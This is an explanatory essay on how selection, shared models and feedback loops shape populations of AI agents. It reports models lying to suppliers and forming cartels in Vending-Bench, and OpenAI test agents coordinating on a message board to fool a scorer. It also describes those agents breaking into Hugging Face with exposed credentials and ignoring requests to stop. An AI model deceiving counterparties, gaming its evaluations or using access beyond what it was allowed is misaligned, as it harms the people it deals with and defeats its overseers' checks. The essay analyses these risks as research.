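| Training | A model's attempts at a task | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | The reward for each attempt |
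| Developers' choice | Candidate models and training methods | The weights, data and methods behind the next model | Test scores, safety findings, cost and expected sales |
| Users' choice | The agents on offer | Revenue, which pays for more agents of the same kind | Price, quality and reputation |
| Copying | Prompts, strategies and notes | Text | Visible success |

Selection can favor a trait at one level and work against it at another. Bluffing may earn a negotiating agent a high reward in training but lead the developer to reject the model after a safety test. If the developer releases the model anyway, customers may prefer it because its bluffing gets them lower prices.

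Selection among AI agents differs from biological selection in several ways. Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism, whereas developers change models on purpose and agents can rewrite their strategies after seeing what failed. An agent can also give its notes to any other agent, while animals cannot pass on learned skills through their genes. A company can start a million copies of a model or withdraw them all, so a type's share of the population can change abruptly. Above all, people largely decide what counts as fitness for agents. A developer may define it as a score in a training programme, for example, rather than by surviving offspring as in biology.

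### The replicator rule

Under the replicator rule, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff relative to the average:

new share = old share × (the type's payoff / average payoff)

Suppose 1% of trading agents use a deceptive strategy that earns $105 a round, while the rest earn $100 honestly. The average is $100.05, so the deceptive share grows to 1% × 105/100.05, or about 1.05%. Each round multiplies the ratio of deceptive to honest agents by 1.05. That ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the two types are equally common after *t* rounds, where 1.05^*t* = 99:

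*t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2

The deceptive strategy therefore spreads to more than half the population in round 95. After 50 rounds its share is still only about 10%, so someone watching the market might see little cause for alarm. With an advantage of 1% instead of 5%, the strategy would take 462 rounds to pass half.

The length of a round depends on whether selection acts on prompts or models. If operators copy successful prompts every day, 95 rounds take about three months. If each round is a new model release, and releases come six weeks apart, as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did, 95 rounds take 11 years. A deceptive prompt can therefore take over a market long before developers' choices have much effect on that market.

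Training can also follow the replicator rule. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that a simple form of learning by reward behaves like this rule when each adjustment is small. Here the "population" is the set of actions a single learner might take. Training a language model is more complicated, but it also makes rewarded behaviour more common.

In a small population, luck also matters, and a lone deceptive agent may vanish before its advantage has any effect. The size of the payoffs then matters too. Under the replicator rule, multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing, because the ratios stay the same. In a common model of imitation, however, an agent compares itself with another and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1*D*)), where *D* is how much more the other agent earned. Increasing the gap from 1 to 10 raises the probability of copying from 52% to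 73%.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) applied this kind of model to a simulated population of 100 agents, each following one of four fixed rules. All four rules coexisted when the stakes were tiny. As the stakes grew, agents that always defected became more common and cooperators became less common. Real language models don't follow fixed rules, but the result is a reason not to rely on low-stakes trials of an agent market.

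### When success depends on what is common

The 5% advantage in the example never changed, which is unrealistic. A strategy's payoff usually depends on how common it and its rivals are, which biologists call frequency dependence. Deception tends to be most profitable when it is rare, because buyers who seldom meet a liar don't check what sellers tell them. If the advantage shrinks by a quarter of a percentage point for every percentage point of the market that deceptive agents hold, it reaches zero when they hold 20%, and their share stops growing.

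Cooperation often pays better the more common it is. In the computing-service example, suppose agents meet in pairs for ten days. Some always flood the service, while others hold back until their partner floods and then flood too. Over the ten days, the agents earn these amounts in dollars:

| | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a constant flooder |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3,000 | 1,900 |
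| **Constant flooder** | 2,200 | 2,000 |

If conditional cooperators make up a share *y* of the population, they earn more on average than the rest when 800*y* is greater than 100(1 − *y*), that is, when *y* is above one ninth. They take over if their share starts above that threshold and die out if it starts below. If pairs meet for 100 days, the threshold falls to about 1%. The same selection rule can therefore produce a cooperative population or a selfish one, depending on the starting share of cooperators and how long pairs keep meeting.

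Selection based on payoffs measured between language models can also have more than one stable outcome. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) gave agents different personas, had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and applied the replicator rule to their average payoffs. When the agents could not communicate, the neutral persona was a stable end point in 86% of draws and the deceptive one in 26%. Both were therefore stable in at least 12% of draws, where either could have taken over, depending on the starting mix.

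Cooperation prevailed more consistently among programs that could read each other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), every simulated population of eight program types ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. With ten types, 97.5% of populations did. The survivors in the eight-type populations always included DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and usually also included CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. Once the defectors are gone, CooperateBot earns as much as programs that cooperate only conditionally. A long period of cooperation may therefore leave a population more vulnerable, because CooperateBot could become common by chance and a new defector could then exploit it.

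### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes tested selection on language models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the agents formed random pairs, and one member of each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount given. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation. After the last round, the half with the most units survived into the next generation. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors.

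If a donor with 10 units gives away 5, it has 5 left and its partner has 20. Together they have 25 units instead of 20, but the donor is now less likely to be among the half of agents that survive. Generosity can therefore last only if other agents later reward it.

Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. This shows that the same selection rule can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the strategies that the underlying model tends to produce. The ranking itself has only historical interest, because all three models are obsolete.

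That tendency also makes the results hard to interpret. If a model always writes slightly more generous strategies than the advice it gets, generosity will increase even if survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out. A control group without selection can separate the model's tendency from the effect of selection, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one. The study also hides the market's rules from the agents so that they can't plan around selection.

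Evidence from newer models suggests that the effect of selection on cooperation depends on the rules agents interact under. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulations, users' preference for successful models spread cooperation when agents had contracts, mediators or repeated dealings, but worked against it in single-round games.

Competition for an audience can also favour dishonesty directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social-media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The simulated audiences were also language models, which may reward exaggeration more or less than people do.

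### What agents learn from training together

Developers increasingly train agents to work with other agents, and different training methods reward different habits. In subagent training, agents learn to carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. Those that defer to the coordinator tend to score well, but they may also defer to a group that is doing something wrong. OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another when they broke into the company Hugging Face, according to Anderson. Limits on how much agents may write also reward terse messages, which people may find harder to monitor.

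Developers could instead reward each agent for its contribution compared with its teammates'. Suppose three agents each contribute 6 points of work, and each one's reward is its own contribution minus the team average. All three get 0. If one agent spends time helping the others, the contributions might become 5, 8 and 8. The team's total rises from 18 to 21, but the helper's reward falls to −2. If that agent instead takes credit for 2 points of a colleague's work, the recorded contributions are 8, 4 and 6, and its reward is 2, although the team's total is still 18. Anderson expects such training to encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. Agents might also disguise their contributions so that others can't take credit for them.

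Competitive training, in which agents make money at one another's expense, may reward lying, threats and attempts to gain power over rivals. It can also teach agents to resist manipulation, a skill they need in a real market. But an agent that has learned to keep its goal whatever others tell it may also resist correction by its principal.

### Lying and cartels in Vending-Bench

The best-documented case of such training involves Anthropic's Claude models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at one location. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used deceptive tactics in these tests, such as forming cartels, lying about refunds and using their control over supplies to dictate a rival's prices.

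Anthropic found that part of Opus 4.7's training, which focused on business skills and resistance to hostile agents, had contributed to its dishonesty. The company left this part out when it trained Opus 4.8, as it explained in a passage quoted in the LessWrong review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that testers found no deception by Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, whereas Anderson writes that the cartels disappeared along with the lying. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually cited the risk of punishment rather than ethics.

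Opus 4.8 also made much less money than Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much to fraudulent wholesalers and paid honest suppliers about twice as much. Its honesty does not explain all of the shortfall, because it also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote its strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better when set to reason less.

Less than two weeks later, another Claude model, Fable 5, also negotiated deceptively. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though the difference could be due to chance. Despite its misconduct, Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the arena.

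Later results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) show no simple link between misconduct and profit. The balances in the table are averages from runs in which each model operated without competitors.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
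| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids; proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

The most profitable model, GPT-6 Astra, was also the most honest. But a year of the simulation cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, the dishonest model, so their final balances after fees were about $14,700 and $14,300. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so a customer who looked only at profit would have no strong reason to choose the honest model.

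The models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. The LessWrong review compares lying to a simulated supplier with lying in the board game Diplomacy, where deception is part of the game. The tests may exaggerate how badly the models would treat real customers. They are better evidence that changing a model's training can change its conduct, although Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differed in other ways.

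### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems even if most developers want safe ones. Companies and armed forces that give their systems more freedom can act faster than cautious rivals, who must then do the same or become less competitive. The deployed systems that gain resources, avoid being switched off and deceive when it benefits them will tend to leave more copies. "Selfish" here means that a system's behaviour helps it spread to the detriment of others, whether or not it consciously wants to.

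Selection can also favour cooperation, and *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) lists five ways this can happen, identified by the biologist Martin Nowak. Organisms may help relatives, return favours, or earn a good reputation by helping others. Cooperators may cluster in a network, and groups of cooperators may outcompete other groups. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people, because they could lead AI systems to cooperate with one another rather than with people.

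Agents have less reason to keep exchanging favours as the favours they receive become less valuable to them. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 and the recipient gains *b*. Two partners who keep exchanging favours each gain *b* − 1 per round. A partner that stops giving gains *b* once and nothing afterwards, because the other stops too. If the chance of another round is *w*, continuing to cooperate is at least as good as stopping when (*b* − 1)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, or *w* ≥ 1/*b*. When a person's help is worth 3 to an agent, a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough. If the agent comes to need people less and their help is worth only 1.25, the chance must be at least 80%. If their help is worth less than 1, the agent does better to stop even if another round is certain.

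One reply to Hendrycks is that developers select deliberately, more like dog breeders than like nature. Anthropic, for example, gave up business performance for honesty when it changed the training for Opus 4.8. But the loss was substantial, and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* asks whether users will accept models that know less about business. If they don't, selection by customers will work against the developer's choice. Anthropic said it was working on training to restore the lost skills without the misconduct. Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in every arena game, but Opus 5.5 refused to join them, which suggests that a bad trait need not be permanent. Opus 5.5 continued to lie, though, which shows how imprecise developers' control over traits still is.

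Customers' choices do little to favour honesty when buyers can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, even though customers want agents they can trust and GPT-6 Astra's score shows that honesty and success are compatible. Fake reviews dominated the public registries of agents, and people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not notice that they were getting worse prices.

Regulation can change which behaviour earns more. In the example with the 5% advantage, suppose a regulator catches 2% of deceptive agents each round and fines them $300. The expected fine is $6, so deception earns $99 instead of $105, and honest agents, which earn $100, gradually replace deceptive ones. But a better-hidden form of deception that the regulator catches only 1% of the time still earns $102 and spreads. To stop it, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $500 or get better at detecting the hidden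 form. Anderson warns of the same problem in training, where adding an AI grader to catch misconduct can teach agents to hide it as long as the misconduct still brings high rewards.

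## Identical behaviour and runaway feedback

If selection favours one model strongly enough, most agents in a market may end up running on it. They can then act alike without copying one another, and a single event can make them all react at once. Their reactions also change the market, which can prompt further reactions, so a small disturbance can grow.

### Why copies make the same choice

A language model uses its weights and the text it has received to calculate a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so the same text gives them the same probabilities. The random picks can make their answers differ, but often add little variety because training tends to concentrate the probability on a few answers. Otherwise, copies differ only in their context (the instructions, files and messages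 they have seen) and in the software that connects them to their tools.

AI agents can show little variety in their choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Even if only ten names had been plausible and all were equally likely, the chance of 18 or more agents choosing the same one would be below one in a billion. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build impressive things, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

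When agents share a resource, acting alike does more harm than having duplicate names. In the computing-service example, two agents that start flooding together cut the companies' combined earnings from $600 to $400 in one step. Simultaneous defection had the same kind of effect in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The job queue failed for a similar reason. An agent can get a free slot by flooding the queue with requests if no other agent does, but they all did, and the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests in one run. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

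### One fault or a hundred

Suppose 100 agents each fail 1% of the time. On average, one agent is failing at any moment, whether or not the failures are connected. The chance of a large failure, however, depends almost entirely on that connection. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail together is

P(10 or more) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), summed from *k* = 10 to 100

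where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of 100. This comes to about one in 13 million. If all the agents share the same fault, they either all work or all fail, and the chance is 1%.

If a common cause accounts for only a tenth of each agent's failures, all 100 agents fail together 0.1% of the time, about 13,000 times as often as ten or more would fail at once if the agents were independent. An operator who monitors one agent would see the same 1% failure rate in all three cases.

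Errors that are harmless on their own can also add up. Suppose 100 traders each push a price $1 too high or too low. If their errors are independent, most cancel out, and the typical net push is √100, or $10. If they all err in the same direction, it is $100. With 10,000 traders, the figures are $100 and $10,000. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested language models as traders and found that their "non-corrective" actions, those that fail to bring a price back towards its true value, were significantly correlated. The correlation grew with the models' capability, so a market could become less stable as its traders improve.

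### Do real deployments differ enough?

Anthropic's agents ran on the same model and often started with identical instructions. Agents in the real world will have different histories and providers. Anthropic acknowledges this and expects real-world agents to vary more than its own did, though still less than people in the same situation.

Different contexts can help prevent identical behaviour. If half the agents had been doing other work, they would not all have flooded the job queue at the same time. But agents often receive the same context when differences matter most. For example, sudden financial news reaches every trader within seconds.

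Using models from different providers may do less to prevent identical behaviour than one would expect, because the models learn from much of the same data. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of trading systems built on language models, cites evidence that errors are correlated across models. In one result, ten forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the standard formula for averages, *n* forecasters with correlation *r* between each pair are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten are equivalent to 1.4 when *r* is about 0.68, and at that level even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5.

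The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), described in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). They gave language models a herding test that researchers had originally run on financial professionals. In such tests, each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. An information cascade begins when participants ignore their own hints and follow the crowd. The models followed their private hints 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the people. Cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the people's.

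Agents that trust their own hints are less prone to imitation, but they can still behave identically. They will make different choices only if their hints differ. If they all read the same report and reason about it in the same way, they will sell together even if they ignore each other.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

A feedback loop arises when the result of an action influences the next action. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen watched one drive up the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. He described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reprints. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies were priced at more than $1.7 million each.

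Both sellers of new copies were using simple pricing programs. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price in every round by

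0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rose by almost 27% a day, doubling about every three days. Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, and eight rounds later it peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At the same growth rate, bordeebook's price would return to its peak in 51 days.

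The outcome depends on whether the product of the two factors is above or below 1. With profnath's rule unchanged, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices rise forever, while a smaller one would have made them fall slowly towards zero. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise. An agent running on a current language model would probably recognise a million-dollar textbook as a mistake, but a wrong share price is much harder to recognise, especially within a few seconds.

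### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and recovered most of it the same day. Hammond and colleagues note that trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the day before.

US regulators traced the start of the crash to an investment company that wanted to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the market. Traders were already nervous. To sell its 75,000 contracts, the company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next.

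High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume without bringing in buyers who would hold the contracts, and the selling program sped up in response. If volume rose from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales target would rise from 900 to 3,600 a minute.

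The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), cited by Hammond and colleagues, later concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers. The crash is therefore a better example of programs with different owners and purposes amplifying a shock that none of them was designed to handle than of algorithms wrecking a calm market by themselves.

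### Cycles, sudden shifts and chaos

The programs in these two cases followed fixed rules, but agents that learn can change their strategies in response to one another and may never settle on stable ones. A single Q-learning program provably finds the best strategy under modest conditions, but two or more with partly conflicting interests can keep cycling through strategies.

Suppose a marketplace's agent decides what share of goods to inspect, and a seller's agent decides what share to fake. Let *x* be the inspection rate and *y* the rate of fakes, both measured in percentage points above their equilibrium levels. More fakes make inspections more worthwhile, and more inspections make faking less profitable. If both agents adjust at the same time, each by a tenth of the other's deviation, then

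- new *x* = *x* + 0.1*y*
- new *y* = *y* − 0.1*x*

Inspections rise, fakes become rare, the marketplace inspects less, and the fakes return. One cycle takes about 63 rounds. The swings also get bigger, because *x*² + *y*² grows by 1% each round. They double in size about every 139 rounds until one of the rates hits 0% or 100%. Both agents spiral away from the equilibrium even though each always adjusts in a sensible direction.

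A cycle can undermine a market's rules even if it does no direct damage. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which automatic bidding agents in these auctions could be unstable and fail to settle on their true values. Language model agents have since shown cycles too, for example in pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues.

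Sometimes a gradual change makes a stable system abruptly unstable. Suppose a group of agents divides its jobs between two identical servers, and each agent responds to any imbalance by shifting enough work to correct 2% of it. If 90 agents react at once, they correct 180% of the imbalance, which leaves 80% of it on the other side. The swings shrink each round and soon die out. With 110 agents, the correction is 220%, and each swing is 20% larger than the last. A 1% imbalance then grows to about 6% in ten rounds. The system becomes unstable when the number of agents passes 100, although no agent has changed its behaviour. In related theoretical work, Leonardos and Piliouras showed in 2022 that a small change in how much learning programs experiment can change the number of equilibria in a game and make stable ones unstable.

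In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until prediction becomes impossible. A standard example is the rule

next share = 4 × share × (1 − share)

This could describe a shortcut that agents adopt while few others use it and abandon once many do. If 30% of agents use it at the start, the share is 99% after nine rounds and 55% after twelve. If 30.01% use it at the start, the share is almost 100% after nine rounds but only 15% after twelve. An observer who measured the initial share to the nearest tenth of a percentage point could not tell the two cases apart.

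Researchers have shown that chaos can arise among learners in games as simple as rock-paper-scissors, and that in some kinds of game it becomes the norm as players are added. But these results mostly concern small, abstract games and simple learning rules. The strict mathematical definition of chaos also applies only to systems without randomness, while language models pick their words partly at random. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. In a 2023 demonstration, one of the few related tests with large models, Fort connected GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in a loop. Whether their outputs stayed stable depended on the first input.

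### What financial authorities have said

Since 2025, central banks have taken the possibility of AI agents trading alike more seriously, though mostly as a future risk. In February 2025, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that agents told to maximise profit might converge on strategies that manipulate markets and fuel bubbles and crashes (The Edge Malaysia, 2025). That October, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but he named herding as a potential one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

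By April 2026, the Bank of England was planning to simulate herding that could amplify sell-offs, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports. It rejected lawmakers' claim that it was just waiting to see what happened. In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". She also considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. In November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported that Hall now warned of collusion, greater volatility and threats to liquidity (the ease of finding someone to trade with). Hall's two statements are compatible because the first was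 about how firms used AI in 2025 and the second was about what autonomous agents could do.

Barr returned to the subject that month, saying that traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt markets more widely. He added that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

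He also warned that agents could move bank deposits automatically when they detect a better interest rate or signs of trouble. Suppose a bank can pay out 10% of its deposits immediately. If customers withdraw 1% a day, it has ten days to borrow money or sell assets. If agents control 15% of the deposits and all withdraw on the same signal, the bank could run short within minutes. Each agent would be serving its customer well, since the last customers to withdraw may have to wait for their money.

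These risks remain limited for now because few financial firms let agents act freely. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The survey counted firms, so it doesn't show what share of trading the agents carried out. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders also expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

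The Bank of England is trying to learn more before agents become common. In Project Logos, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to study AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. It has also considered a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

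### Halts, staggered updates and diverse models

A trading halt interrupts a feedback loop and gives slower traders time to step in, as the five-second pause did in 2010. But a badly designed halt can speed up a fall, because traders rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. AI agents could make such a rush worse, since they can track the threshold exactly and react faster than people. The fall may also resume after the pause if copies of one model still try to sell.

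The Bank of England is also researching "kill switches" for AI trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A switch that turned off many agents at once could stop a wave of selling, but it would also remove any buyers among them. "Trading Agents or Market Crashers?" fed language models' decisions into a simulated market to test controls that market rules already require. None of the academic designs it rated had implemented these controls.

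When agents update at different times, each can respond to the corrections others have already made. If the 110 agents in the server example took turns, each would correct 2% of the imbalance left by the previous ones. After the last agent's turn, 0.98^110, or about 11%, of the original imbalance would remain, and the growing swings would disappear. In the inspection example, taking turns would stop the cycle from growing but would not end it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might require the most important systems to update at different times. Regulators might also limit how much and how often agents learn, or how many can interact.

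Computer networks often use a similar method, in which a program waits longer after each failed request. If an agent in Anthropic's queue had waited one second after its first failure and doubled the wait each time, it would have sent at most 12 requests in an hour, compared with 108,000 at 30 requests a second. But an agent that ignored the rule would get more slots than agents that followed it, so the system would have to enforce the waiting times.

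Diverse models reduce the chance that every agent fails at once, but they can make smaller failures more common. If all agents use one model with a fault that appears 1% of the time, they all fail 1% of the time. If they are split equally among four models with independent faults, they all fail only once in 100 million times, but 3.9% of the time at least a quarter of them fail. A market that can survive losing a quarter of its agents would benefit greatly. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different models' errors are correlated. Agents using different models would also sell together if their principals had all told them to sell after a 5% fall.

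## Abilities and goals that exist only at the level of the group

Agents can combine into a group that does things none of its members could do alone, or that seems to pursue an aim none of them has. Hammond and colleagues call this collective agency and list it as one of seven risk factors. It differs from agents merely behaving alike, as when copies of one model all sell at the same moment without working together.

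A group's abilities are fairly easy to establish, because an observer can check whether the group completes a job that no member could complete alone. Its goals are harder to establish because they can't be observed directly. Hammond and colleagues consider it reasonable to ascribe a goal to a group if doing so helps to predict what the group will do. For example, an ant colony tends to settle on the shorter of two paths to food, although no ant compares the paths. Ants on the shorter path return sooner, so scent builds up faster on that path and attracts more ants. Someone who assumes that the colony "wants" the shorter path will still predict correctly where most ants will walk.

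In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no risky example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The best candidate since then is an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had instructed them to. OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. There are two first-hand accounts from OpenAI's side. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of the safety lab Redwood Research. It examines about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts.

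The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret code called the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place to leave messages for other agents and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

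The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they tried to fool it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, where most of them were trying to learn how the scorer worked. This effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

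Accounts of the motive differ. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the press commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, whereas the investigators said the agents weren't after its answers. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. The two motives overlapped. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the transcripts and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work carefully.

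### What the agents could do together

An agent working alone can't find out how its work is scored, because it stops running once it submits. On the message board, some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would show the others how the scoring worked. One experiment revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

Projects also lasted longer than the agents that began them. The agent that started the board passed its research to another with the same task and a much larger budget. While active, the second agent coordinated hundreds of agents and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but nobody tested this by giving a lone agent the same total budget.

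The agents developed rules as they went along. They claimed ownership of projects, asked one another to pause, and vetoed plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them had published keys by the end of 13 July. These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. OpenAI also describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

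### Did the group have a goal?

If the group had a goal of beating the scorer, we would expect its members to give up some of their own chances for it and to drop projects that didn't serve it, and they did both. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment, and it eventually agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero. The main coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no link between the company's servers and the ExploitGym programs.

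The volunteers often sacrificed little, however. Many thought they had already spoiled their own chances by looking at a flag they had not earned. The agent that first proposed the scorer experiments removed its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high. Nearly every member also wanted to pass the test, and a reliable way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. The incident is therefore a strong example of a collective ability, but it is a doubtful example of a collective goal because the members already had much the same goal individually.

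A more sceptical reading, based on Anderson's point about how the agents found one another, is that each was already misbehaving and the group added little. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, so some of the tendency predates the July board. The transcripts also can't show what similar agents would have done without the board, because the investigators received records only of agents connected with the board or the intrusion. Suppose OpenAI launched 24,000 agents, 5% of them were willing to break the rules, and only those found the board. All 1,200 agents on the board would already have been rule-breakers, so their high rate of participation would not be evidence of peer influence.

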